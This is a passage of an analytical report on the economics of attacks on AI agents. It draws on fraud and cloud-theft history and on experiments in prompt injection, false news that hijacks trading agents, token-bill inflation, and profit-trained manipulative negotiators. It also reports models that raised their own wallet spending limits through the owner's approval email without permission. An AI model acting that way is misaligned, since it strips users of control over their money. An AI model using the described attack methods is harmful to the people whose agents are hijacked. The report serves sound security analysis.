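Small thefts may also be safer for the thief. A person who logs in to pay a bill might notice a $10 payment she didn't make. If her agent makes dozens of small purchases a week, she may never look at them, and the chance of discovery could fall below the 0.07% that made this strategy unattractive.

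Criminals also targeted whoever could approve a payment most easily. When banks got better at spotting malware, criminals persuaded customers to give up their codes, and later to send the money themselves. If banks make customers harder to deceive, criminals may target the customers' AI agents next. Checking the payee's name would again stop only some of the fraud, because an agent can pay a dishonest seller whose name and account details are correct.

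Deceiving people takes much more labour than deceiving agents, though. The average romance scam in 2025 involved 9.7 payments, and someone had to keep the victim's trust throughout. An attacker who plants text for agents to read doesn't have to keep up a conversation, however many agents read it. So the growth of authorised fraud, which took years, may be a poor guide to how fast theft from agents could grow.

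Refunds would also be harder to design. A bank that refunds a stolen-password transfer relies on being able to tell the thief from the customer, which is harder when the customer's own agent makes the payment. If banks refunded every payment that a customer blamed on hijacking, a dishonest customer could plant text for her own agent to read, have it pay a friend and claim the money back. Banks made password transfers reversible because of the same risk that customers would fake a theft.

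## Historical evidence: what attackers did when firms moved to the cloud

Until the mid-2000s, most firms kept their records and software on computers they owned. Amazon then began renting out storage and computing power over the internet, and Microsoft, Google and others followed. Some cloud companies rent out bare machines, while others offer finished programs, such as a sales database, that run on the provider's computers.

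Firms that moved to the cloud delegated systems and data, whereas online-banking customers had delegated authority over money. Many firms also let the provider bill them without a fixed limit. Anyone with the right password or key (a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password) could now use a firm's systems from anywhere.

Providers and customers divide the work of protecting these systems, an arrangement known as shared responsibility. Suppose the bakery owner keeps her customer list in an online database. The provider guards its data centers, repairs flaws in the software and keeps her data separate from other customers'. She decides who gets a password and which other programs may read the list. A thief who guesses her password can get into the database without breaking into the provider's systems.

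### Stealing computing power

An attacker who broke into a firm's own server could use that one server, but an attacker who has the key to a firm's cloud account can rent hundreds of machines in the firm's name, up to the limit the firm or the provider has set.

Cryptocurrency gave thieves a use for those machines. Some cryptocurrencies pay new coins to whoever performs certain calculations, a process called mining, so a thief can turn computing power into money without a buyer or a money mule. The victim doesn't have to be rich or have any secrets. A bakery's cloud account can mine coins as well as a bank's, so thieves have far more viable targets than they do for most thefts.

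Miners also exploit new flaws quickly. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in React Server Components, a popular tool for building websites, that became public in late 2025. Within about 48 hours of its disclosure, attackers were using the flaw to install mining software on other people's machines.

More recently, attackers have started stealing access to AI models, which cloud providers charge for by use. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described attackers who did this with stolen cloud credentials. Brucato's employer, the security firm Sysdig, estimated that such a theft could cost a victim $46,000 a day, and later raised the estimate to $100,000. MSSP Alert reports that one victim owed $30,000 after three hours. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports that these attackers' requests to AI models rose tenfold in July 2024.

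Some victims have since had bills as large as Sysdig's higher estimate. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers break-ins at several cloud and AI providers. Citing that report, Sugue (2026) writes in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a single day. Some victims' charges reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access, according to *LLMjacking* (David, 2026).

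Thieves resell much of what they steal. David describes a service called Jet Night that sells unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month. Google believes the service runs on stolen keys. At that price, a reseller would need nearly 1,700 subscribers to earn in a month what the worst-hit victims owed after a day, so the victim's bill is a poor measure of the thief's income. But selling subscriptions makes it much easier to turn stolen access into money, because nobody can take back computing that a customer has already used.

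### How quickly attackers find a leaked key

Developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and firms sometimes leave stored files open to anyone who has the address. Searching the internet for these mistakes by hand would cost more than it brought in, but a script can do it for almost nothing. A firm that publishes a key by mistake may therefore have it stolen by an attacker who knew nothing about the firm.

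Researchers measure how soon someone uses an exposed key by planting honeypots, which are decoys meant to attract attackers. In 2023 the security firm Orca left working keys to Amazon's cloud in several places. Someone used the key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, within two minutes. A key in an open storage folder was first used after about eight hours, and one in a store of packaged software after nearly four months. The differences probably reflect how easily a script can search each place. The first person to try a key may also have been another researcher, so these times don't necessarily show how soon a theft would follow.

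Leaked keys can also stay useful to attackers for years. Google Cloud describes intruders who got into a firm in late 2025 with Amazon keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 breach of a company that stores passwords. The firm could have made the keys useless at any time in those three years by replacing them.

### Old passwords to new data

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. At the end of 2023, hackers learned that many large firms had uploaded huge amounts of customer data to Snowflake accounts that required only a username and password. They then searched criminal markets for stolen Snowflake logins and began taking data from the accounts, according to Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (2024).

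The logins came from malware that collects passwords from infected computers, and some were several years old, according to CyberScoop. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, worked with Snowflake to trace them. The two companies found that credentials for at least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had already been exposed, TechTarget reports.

Criminals could already get these passwords. Attackers became interested in them because of the data that firms had since stored in the accounts they opened, much as linking a bank account to an agent can make it worth hijacking.

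The Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* gives unusually full financial figures for this kind of crime. Connor Moucka and his partners stole data from at least 165 firms in 2024 and threatened to publish it. They collected over $2.5 million in ransoms, while the firms lost over $9.5 million. Moucka himself made at least $495,000.

The ransoms averaged about $15,000 per firm but varied greatly. The telephone company AT&T, which lost call records covering nearly all its customers, reportedly paid $370,000. If the official total includes that payment, AT&T supplied about 15% of it. Finding logins in bulk took little effort, but the gang still had to threaten each firm separately, so the crime was partly scalable and partly targeted.

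Attackers also risk punishment. Moucka pleaded guilty in August 2026, and a former US soldier who worked with him got 70 months in prison (Markovic, 2026, *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts*).

### One supplier with access to hundreds of firms

The Snowflake thieves needed a separate login for each firm. In August 2025, another group got into hundreds of firms through a single supplier, Salesloft, whose AI chat agent Drift talks to visitors on companies' websites. Many customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records. Drift accessed those accounts with tokens, which are credentials that let one program use another without logging in each time.

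*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves used those tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from about August 8 to August 18. They then searched the data for passwords, Amazon keys and Snowflake tokens that would get them into more systems. Google knew of over 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News (2025), more than four times the number in the Snowflake case.

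Requiring a code at login would have stopped many of the Snowflake thefts, but it doesn't stop someone who already has a token. Narrower permissions did help. The thieves also had tokens for Drift's email feature, but these opened only the Google email accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift.

The thieves stole the tokens of Drift, an AI agent, and used them directly, so they didn't need to hijack the agent. Making Drift better at ignoring planted instructions would not have helped. The case shows how valuable an agent's access is to thieves, but not how easily an agent can be fooled.

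### What large providers can do

Concentration also helps defenders. Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026) reports that Snowflake responded to the thefts by enforcing multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond the password. On August 20, 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token at once. If hundreds of firms had run their own chat software, each would have had to discover the theft and replace its own keys.

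Providers can also use safer default settings to protect customers who never change them. Google Cloud says its safer defaults have closed off some of the easier ways for attackers to get in. It also stresses that recent attacks did not breach its core infrastructure, and Snowflake (2024) found no evidence that a flaw in or breach of its own platform caused the thefts.

Both companies have an interest in this account, since it puts the weakness on the customer's side. It may well be accurate, but the customer's side isn't always the best place to fix a problem. Although each Snowflake customer could have turned on the second login check, Snowflake could also have required it for everyone, which it did only after the thefts.

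### How intruders get in now

The main industry reports for 2026 show how intruders got in during 2025. The table's Verizon figures come from eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), Mandiant's overall figures from Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), and Mandiant's cloud figures from SecurityWeek. The last column covers Google Cloud customers in the second half of 2025. A dash means these sources give no figure.

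| Way in | Verizon, all breaches | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases | Google Cloud customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 31% | 32% | 6% | 44.5% |
| Stolen or weak credentials | 13% | – | 16% | 27.2% |
| Deceiving staff by phone | – | 11% | 23% | – |
| Phishing emails | – | – | 15% | – |
| A compromised supplier | – | – | 17% | – |
| Wrong settings | – | – | – | 21.0% |

Software flaws were a much less common way into the cloud systems that Mandiant investigated than into systems in general, probably because a large provider repairs the software. But the table only shows how attackers got in, so it can't tell us whether break-ins became less likely. A firm could move to the cloud, suffer fewer attacks through software flaws and lose just as much to fraudulent phone calls. To know whether the cloud is safer, we would need to compare the number of incidents per firm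 among similar firms that do and don't use it, and none of these figures allow that.

The two cloud columns also seem to conflict. One likely reason is that Mandiant's cases include finished programs such as Salesforce, which the provider patches, so intruders go after logins. Google Cloud's customers often run their own software on rented machines and sometimes fail to update it, which leaves flaws that intruders can exploit. In both settings, attackers concentrate on what the customer must maintain. The samples also differ, since Mandiant sees firms that called in investigators and Google counts only a subset of what it observes.

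Google Cloud reports that the share of break-ins exploiting software flaws rose from 2.9% in the first half of 2025 to 44.5% in the second, while the share exploiting weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. Google suggests that its better protection of credentials may have pushed attackers towards software, which would be an example of displacement.

These percentages can't show that. If credentials had led to exactly as many break-ins as before and only attacks on software had surged, the share due to credentials would still have fallen to about 27%. Attackers may have added a new method without giving up the old one. AI finding more flaws is one possible explanation for the change in shares, but a Google insider's commentary on Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026) warns that "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct".

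Verizon's figures need similar care. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), software flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. But SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the number of confirmed breaches in the data nearly doubled in a year, from 12,195 to more than 22,000. If the additional breaches came from different kinds of firms or investigators, the shares of flaws and stolen credentials could have changed even if attackers did nothing new. The data also end in October 2025, before the recent surge in flaws found with AI.

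### What the cloud case can show

Firms chose whether to move to the cloud, so there is no control group. Firms that moved early were probably larger or more technically skilled than those that waited, and they may have attracted different attackers.

Some of what looks like an effect of the cloud might have happened without it, because cryptocurrency and ransomware grew in the same years. Without cryptocurrency, a thief with a stolen cloud account would have had much less use for its computing power, and the Snowflake gang would have found ransoms harder to collect. Gangs also steal data from firms' own servers and demand payment for it.

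Recent thefts are also easier to count, because since December 2023 US regulators have required listed companies to disclose serious cyberattacks promptly. None of these figures include attacks that nobody noticed.

The Snowflake case is better evidence than the yearly totals because criminals had some of the passwords for years before anyone used them in these thefts, so a new way of stealing passwords probably doesn't explain them. Attackers acted after learning that valuable data had arrived and that the accounts had no second login check. The case doesn't show how much each discovery mattered.

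### From cloud accounts to agents

AI agents share several of the cloud's weaknesses. Many hold standing credentials so that they can work while their users are away, and users often give them broad permissions to avoid granting new ones later. Thousands of agents may also depend on the same supplier, so a single theft like the one from Salesloft could expose them all. Coker (2026) reports in *Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers* that, according to the security firm Darktrace, attackers increasingly exploit the trust that comes with delegated access instead of breaking through defences.

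Cloud attackers still had to use the stolen access themselves. The Drift attackers wrote database queries, exported the results, searched them for keys and tried to hide their activity. The Snowflake attackers had to work out what they had stolen and whom to threaten. This work limited how much a small group could do with access to hundreds of firms.

Attackers have begun to automate some of their work. Google Cloud describes a case in which attackers used language models to help collect credentials, and went from one developer's computer to full control of a firm's cloud account in less than 72 hours. Their malware used an AI tool already on the developer's computer, much as someone who hijacks an agent can make it search its user's files. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) warns that a single poisoned data source can let an attacker use a trusted agent to explore a firm's systems.

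An attacker who plants text on a web page instead of using a stolen key gives up some control, because they may never find out why an agent ignored the text. With a stolen key, they could see an error and try another query.

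## Controlled experiments: what attacks on agents achieve and what they earn

The history of banking and the cloud shows how criminals behaved over many years, but too much changed at once to isolate the effect of delegation. In an experiment, researchers can run an attack on an agent hundreds of times and change one thing between runs. They can also count failed attacks, which criminals seldom report.

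Experiments on agents, however, measure different things. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in hijacking agents. In one scenario, planted text gets an email agent to hide a contract deadline from its user. The attack succeeds and the user may lose the contract, but nobody pays the attacker. If the bakery's agent pays a false invoice for $480, the attack also succeeds. The owner loses $480, or nothing if her bank refunds her, and the thief gains about $96 if a fifth of the money is left after cash-out, as in the worked example.

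An attack's success rate can therefore be a poor guide to the victim's loss or the attacker's gain, which can also differ widely from each other. Most experiments measure only the success rate (p in the economic model), but whether a thief would attack depends on the gain.

### Why trading agents believe false news

Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. The agent saw a company's recent share prices, some standard indicators, its own holdings and the news, then decided whether to buy, sell or hold. An attack counted as a success if it changed that decision or the number of shares. The agent made the same decision in all 150 runs without an attack, so chance can't explain the results.

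The study covered about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. In the main test, injected instructions succeeded 14% of the time and false information 62%. Two false reports about executive scandals, each about 30 words long, changed the decision on every stock in every run.

The comparison puts the injected instructions at a slight disadvantage. A quarter of them were designed to misuse an agent's tools, which this agent didn't have, and excluding those raises the rate to 16%. Many of the rest were variations on an old trick that developers have had years to train against. But nobody had tuned the false reports to this agent either.

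The agent resisted injected instructions because they conflicted with its developer's instructions, such as to follow price trends. A false report of an arrest doesn't conflict with the developer's instructions, so an agent that follows them better will more reliably make the trade the attacker wants.

A larger model is better at resisting false claims when the agent has data to check them against. GPT-4o ignored made-up price indicators, which contradicted the real ones it was given, while GPT-4o-mini was misled by 20% of them. False reports of events changed 93% of GPT-4o's decisions, because nothing in its data could contradict them. The newer GPT-5 fits this explanation less well, since it was misled by false events 43% of the time and by made-up indicators 60% of the time, even though it also had the real indicators. These tests used only five stocks, so the rates are rough.

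The agent also judged reports by their style. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording from one false report, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Real breaking news has the same features, so an agent that distrusted them would miss real events. In a test on three stocks, adding up to 240 other headlines to the feed made no difference, so an attacker doesn't have to drown out the rest of the news.

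None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Wang and Saxena argue that traders will keep using small, fast models anyway, because news loses its value within seconds or minutes. A test can also make a cautious model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its trade when the test marked the false item as adversarial, but changed it 46% of the time when the same item appeared as an ordinary headline.

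### From $16,000 of orders to $10 of profit

Wang and Saxena also replayed two months of real prices for six stocks to see what the attacks did to an account. The agent had $10,000 of its owner's money and could borrow another $10,000. Each piece of false good news led it to buy about $16,000 of shares.

The attacker got the agent to put that $16,000 into shares, so whether the owner lost money depended on how the shares then performed. A single false report changed the final balance by an average of only $30 if it pushed the agent to buy, or $125 if it pushed the agent to sell. Repeated false bad news cost the owner an average of $309 over the two months. Repeated false good news left the owner $1,309 better off on average, but only $590 without one stock that did very well.

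The attacker doesn't get the $16,000 either. A large order pushes the price up slightly, so the agent overpays a little. An attacker who bought the shares before posting the false story could sell them at the higher price. Wang and Saxena estimate that this would earn the attacker about $10 per agent, within a range of $5 to $20, for a company whose shares trade thinly. They didn't measure it, and the figure would be lower for the larger companies in their replay.

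Ten dollars is about 0.06% of the $16,000 order. If we treated the order as L in the economic model, the attacker's share m would be about 0.06%, compared with 20% in the worked example. An attacker who makes an agent trade gains only from a small change in the price, whereas one who gets it to pay a false invoice receives the payment itself.

To earn even the $10, an attacker needs money to invest, a brokerage account and good timing, none of which Wang and Saxena gave their attacker. The attacker also has to know which way the agents will trade, which seems feasible, since 87% of the changed decisions in one set of tests went in the intended direction. The brokerage account may be the bigger problem, because brokers normally check who their customers are, and investigators can look for people who bought just before a false report.

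But one false report can reach many agents. If each hijacked agent is worth $10, an attack that costs $150 breaks even at 15 hijacked agents. At a 62% success rate, about 25 agents would have to read the report. A thousand hijacked agents would bring in $10,000.

This assumes that each agent's order has the same effect however many others are buying, but agents that buy the same shares together push up the price for one another. Suppose one agent's order raises the price by an eighth of a percent, so that on average the agent pays about half of that, or $10, too much. If the increases simply add up, the result is roughly this:

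| Agents buying | Total overpaid at a flat $10 each | Total overpaid if price increases add up | Final price increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | 0.125% |
| 10 | $100 | $1,000 | 1.25% |
| 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 | 12.5% |

The third column is too high for large groups, because people who doubted the story would start selling long before the price rose 12.5%. The attacker also gets only part of the money, since it goes to everyone who sells to the agents. An attacker who bought $5,000 of shares beforehand would make at most $625 from a 12.5% rise. One with $500,000 of shares could make much more, but buying that many shares in a small company would itself raise the price.

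So this attack is far more rewarding for people who already have money to trade than for an ordinary thief. Wang and Saxena do not say how many agents would have to read the same feed to make the attack worthwhile.

### Running up the victim's bill

Some attacks cost the victim money that the attacker doesn't receive. Model providers usually charge for the text a model reads and writes, and an agent on a long task often rereads its earlier results at every step. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one of the agent's tools and makes it return far more text than the task needs.

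If each of N calls to the tool adds T tokens, and the model rereads everything each time, the rereading comes to

N(N − 1)/2 · T

tokens. With 1,000 tokens per call, ten calls lead to 45,000 tokens of rereading and 20 calls to 190,000. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the bill.

Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions on six model families and estimated the cost of 69 attacks and nine ordinary sessions, using list prices rather than actual bills. The most expensive attack cost $3.40 and the most expensive ordinary session 2.5 cents, a ratio of 136. The median attack cost 72 cents and the median ordinary session 1.4 cents, a ratio of about 50. Nine ordinary sessions is a very small sample, and many legitimate tasks cost far more than 2.5 cents.

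This experiment measures the victim's loss well, but the money goes to the company that runs the AI model, not to the attacker. In the economic model m is therefore zero, and the attack can't pay for itself. It might still suit a vandal, a competitor or someone who demands payment to stop.

The losses are small in any case, averaging 82 cents per attack. At that rate, causing a loss of $10,000 would take about 12,000 sessions. Thieves with stolen keys to AI models have run up bills of about $100,000 in a day, and they could sell what they stole.

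A spending cap limits this loss but can also stop useful work. With a fixed cap of ten cents, agents finished 13 of 24 legitimate tasks. They finished 22 when the cap rose as they made progress that the software could verify.

### Spending limits the agent can change

A spending limit protects the user only if the agent can't raise it. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested this at Cornell Tech and Yale with a commercial cryptocurrency wallet that held about $10 and had a daily limit of one cent. Raising the limit required the owner's approval, but the agent had access to the email account that handled those approvals. When asked to pay invoices above the limit, nine of ten models raised the limit themselves in at least one of 20 runs.

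That test involved no attacker, but it shows that the limit in a user's settings may not be the real one. If a hijacked agent can raise its own limit, L is whatever the account holds, and the $50 limit in the worked example would no longer make the attack unprofitable.

A separate test did include an attacker, who emailed an agent that had only been asked to summarise the inbox. Five of the ten models raised the limit and paid the attacker at least once. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek did so often, while the GPT and Claude models largely resisted.

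Unlike the trading study, this test measured the attacker's gain directly, in real money. Each successful payment was worth two cents. Breckenridge and colleagues didn't test whether the models would refuse a request for $200 more often, so multiplying the success rate by the balance of a larger account could overestimate the attacker's gain.

Limits can hold when the agent cannot change them, as they did in the *APort Vault* contest. After the Cornell Tech and Yale tests, the wallet's maker, Circle, began warning users not to give an agent access to the email account used for approvals.

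### An opponent that learns from its profits

In most experiments, people write the attacks or decide what a good one looks like. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) let a program find an opponent's attacks by trial and error, and nobody told the opponent to deceive anyone. The program wrote many versions of the opponent's instructions, played each against the target agent, kept those with the highest average profit and varied them again.

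The opponent and its targets played four economic games. In the simplest one, two players divide 100 points, and each must first cover costs of 30 points. That leaves 40 points of profit to share. If they can't agree, both get zero, so neither player has to accept a loss. Before training, the opponent made a profit of 20 to 22 points, about half of the total. The table shows the averages over 20 games against each model.

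| Target model | Opponent's profit before training | Opponent's profit after training | Target's profit after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

All six targets lost points on average, although they could have avoided any loss by refusing. GPT-5.2's row is unusual because the two profits add up to 26 instead of 40. This implies that it refused about seven of the 20 deals, for a profit of zero, and lost about 20 points in each of the other 13.

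This experiment measures loss and gain together, since every extra point the opponent takes from a deal comes from the target. But the gain is in game points, before subtracting the cost of searching for a good strategy. The program also tuned its opponent to one target in one game, so the results better represent an attacker who has practised on the victim's exact model than one who hasn't.

The search mostly found misleading claims about the rules, false deadlines and appeals to made-up authority, and rarely commands to ignore earlier instructions. This agrees with the trading study, and it is good evidence because the program selected only for profit. Such attacks are also hard to recognise, since a supplier who misleads the bakery's agent about the price of flour may look like a tough negotiator.

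Wang and colleagues then gave each target a short list of lessons drawn from its own worst games. Against the same opponent, every target now made a profit of between 1.6 and 9.3 points, still much less than the 20 points of an even split. In preliminary tests, most targets also held up against retrained opponents, but some needed further rounds of lessons.

### Success rates in different kinds of work

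The broadest of these experiments measures only whether attacks succeed. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, across 14 fields of work. In 1,998 of its tests, a user asks an agent for something harmless and a third party tries to hijack the agent. Software then checks what happened, for example whether an unauthorised payment went through, so an agent that sends the money counts as hijacked whatever it says afterwards.

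The table shows the success rates of these attacks against four of the eight tested agents, in selected fields. OpenClaw is a program for running agents on one's own computer, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

| Field | GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's toolkit | GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | Gemini 3 Pro in Google's toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 fields | 46.7% | 35.6% | 25.2% | 55.7% |
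| Office work | 63.1% | 26.1% | 35.8% | 65.9% |
| Coding | 79.3% | 65.3% | 56.0% | 77.9% |
| Finance | 40.4% | 26.2% | 7.1% | 60.0% |
| Medicine | 47.2% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 49.1% |
| Research | 7.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 16.2% |

An agent's overall score poorly predicts how well it does in any single field. Of the four agents, Claude Code did best in finance, by a wide margin, and worst in medicine.

Chen and colleagues found that agents were often more careful around payments and purchases. Five of the eight agents did better in finance than they did overall, and three did worse. Where agents are more careful with money, p is lower for the agents with a high L, so the economic model overstates what a thief would earn when it multiplies the average p by the average L.

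Every attack in the set had already beaten an agent that ran GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's toolkit, and the tests measure how well those attacks carried over to other agents, so the percentages don't show how often a typical attack works. This selection may partly explain why GPT-5.2 did worse in OpenAI's toolkit than in OpenClaw. The results also don't measure the value of each success, so an attack that deletes a file counts the same as one that transfers money.

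Results depend heavily on which attacks are tested. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt 12 known attacks on products that companies had already released and ran them on five models. The attacks caused harm in two of 180 sessions, about 1%. Developers have had time to prepare for attacks that are already public, whereas Chen and colleagues used attacks that a program had refined until they worked. The 1% figure therefore probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve, while Chen and colleagues' figure probably overstates what one who makes little effort would achieve. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* likewise describes its competition results as an upper bound, not a real-world frequency.

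For the same reason, the 62% for false news and the 55.7% for Gemini 3 Pro aren't comparable. The 62% includes any change to a trade, while the 55.7% includes only attacks that fully achieved a harmful goal. Comparisons within one study, such as between false news and injected instructions on the same trading agent, are safer.

### Experiments that change authority or autonomy

To test directly how delegation affects attackers, researchers would give one model different spending limits or amounts of human review and measure what attackers gained in each case. No such experiment appears to have been published, but several studies keep the model fixed and change something related.

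When Wang and Saxena told their agent to trade aggressively, false news changed its decision 70% of the time, compared with 55% when they told it to trade moderately and 28% when they told it to trade conservatively. The conservative instruction fully protected the agent's decisions on the three stocks it had planned to leave alone, but gave no protection on the two it had planned to buy. These instructions change how readily the agent acts, but not its permissions or the amount of review.

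They also split the work among several agents built on the same model. When three analysts reported to a fourth agent, which summarised their views for the trader, false information succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 75% for a single agent. When the analysts debated one another instead, it succeeded 74% of the time, because the false story came to look like a consensus. An extra reviewer is therefore useful only if it checks the claim independently.

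*APort Vault* kept the attacks the same and changed the software between the model's decision and the payment. At one level, the model had instructions to attempt the transfer, so only the outside software could stop it. This shows whether a limit holds once an attacker has fooled the agent, but not whether a higher limit would have attracted more attackers.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* comes closest to testing autonomy. It reran incidents with the same model, changing one condition, and found that the models caused no harm when the agent had to get confirmation or when software tracked where its data came from. Confirmation may work better in a laboratory than when the bakery owner is checking her fortieth invoice of the week, so the confirmation result is probably the most that review could achieve.

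In the same experiment, incidents without an attacker caused more harm than those with planted instructions. Much of that harm came from agents with unchecked authority. Giving an agent more authority can therefore cause harm even if no one attacks it, and a user who loses money may have trouble telling whether an attacker was responsible.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security rated a flaw in Anthropic's browser agent as high severity by default, but as critical for users who let the agent act without asking. The economic model would predict a higher rating for the more autonomous setting, but the rating is an expert judgement, not a measurement.

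A proper test could give agents running the same model spending limits of $50, $500 and $5,000, with and without an owner who approves payments. Participants would pay their own costs and keep part of whatever they took. They would also need to choose their own targets, because they might all spend their time on the $5,000 agents even if attacks succeeded equally often at all three limits, and an experiment that assigned targets would not show that preference.

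## Controlled experiments: what an attack costs when AI does the work

The experiments above mostly measured attackers' success and gains, but profit also depends on what an attack costs. A few other experiments have measured the cost of the work behind a crime by giving a language model one task at a time and totaling the expense. Most of these tests target ordinary computers and inboxes, but someone who attacks AI agents has to pay for much of the same work.

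The best-known prices come from Carlini and colleagues, who published their tests in May 2025 to support their argument that models could let attackers combine depth with breadth. Their equation, which the economic model above expanded, is

value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

where an exploit is a working way to use a software flaw. When people do the work, the last term doesn't shrink in step with the number of users. Attacking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with 10 million, but nowhere near 1,000 times cheaper. If an exploit costs $1,000 to build and earns 25 cents per user, for example, any program with fewer than 4,000 users is safe from a thief who wants a profit.

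Models make mistakes, which keeps them out of many jobs. Carlini and colleagues point out that mistakes matter less in an attack, because if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. That holds as long as failed attempts don't alert anyone.

### Searching stolen email

In one test, Carlini and colleagues searched the half-million Enron emails for passwords. A standard tool for finding secrets in a firm's own files found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600 and was right more than 95% of the time. The tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100.

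Per password, the tool is much cheaper, at about half a cent against 10 to 17 cents. But a thief could run the tool anyway, so what matters is the price of the extra passwords that only the model finds. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model is the better choice if a password is worth more than 40 cents, or a card number more than $4.48. The card figure is higher because the model had fewer extra cards to find. At these prices, it implies only about 13 to 22 of them. (With the rounded counts above, the password figure would be slightly lower, at 20 to 33 cents.)

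The calculation leaves out the labour cost of weeding out false hits. Including it would favour the model, since about three in ten of the tool's hits were wrong. But people email passwords far less often than they did in 2002, so the same spending would find fewer passwords in a modern inbox.

Reading for meaning cost much more. Only one of the models could reliably spot the executive's affair, and running it on every email would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that would be $20 per employee, a high price for checking whether someone has a secret.

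Models also weaken the accidental protection that some people had because standard tools for finding passwords work poorly in their language. When Carlini and colleagues translated a set of documents into other languages, the standard tool found roughly 330 passwords in English but only 21 in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The model's count stayed within 6% of its English result in every language.

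Even when a model can read each item cheaply, an attack can lose money if valuable items are rare. In another test, a model scanned a million random images from the web at about one cent each and found 12 with real, sensitive financial information. Each of those 12 cost over $800 to find, far more than most of them could be worth to a thief.

### The same search at 2026 prices

AI has become much cheaper since those tests. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it falls about 47-fold (13^1.5) over 18 months. The Enron password search would then cost about $1.30 to $2.10, roughly the same as the standard tool.

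This extrapolation may not hold. The average comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*), and none of them involves searching email. Even among these benchmarks, the yearly fall ranged from about 7-fold for some games to 19-fold for some mathematics.

How long models have had an ability matters more. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall about 75-fold a year when models first reach a given level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Finding passwords in email was already an old ability in 2025. The original GPT-4, from 2023, could do it almost as well as the small model that Carlini and colleagues used, but cost over 100 times as much. If prices fall at the slower rate, the search would now cost about $6 to $10.

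Other measurements show smaller falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses over 21,000 posted prices to build a quality-adjusted price index, which fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models that reason at length use more tokens.

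The table applies each rate to the Enron search.

| Rate of price decline | Fall per year | Cost of the search after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Average over five benchmarks | 13-fold | $1.30–$2.10 |
| Same benchmarks, two years after models reach a level | 4.7-fold | $6–$10 |
| Slower of the two mathematics tests | 3.2-fold | $10–$17 |
| Quality-adjusted market prices | 2.1-fold | $20–$33 |
| Price per completed task | None | $60–$100 |

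The second row probably fits this job best. An attacker can pick the cheapest model that works, and Roodman and Bye track the price of that model, whereas Zhu follows prices across the whole market. Finding a password also takes little reasoning, so the growth in tokens should matter less than for a long task with many steps. At $10, the extra passwords cost less than three cents each.

Prices could also rise again. AI companies have made large losses, as one reader points out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, so customers may be paying less than the service costs to provide. But attackers don't have to buy from these companies. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. Someone who owns such a card pays for little more than electricity to run them.

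### Finding flaws in software few people use

Carlini and colleagues also had a model examine 200 browser extensions that each had fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54 as possibly vulnerable. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that 19 were vulnerable, three of them seriously.

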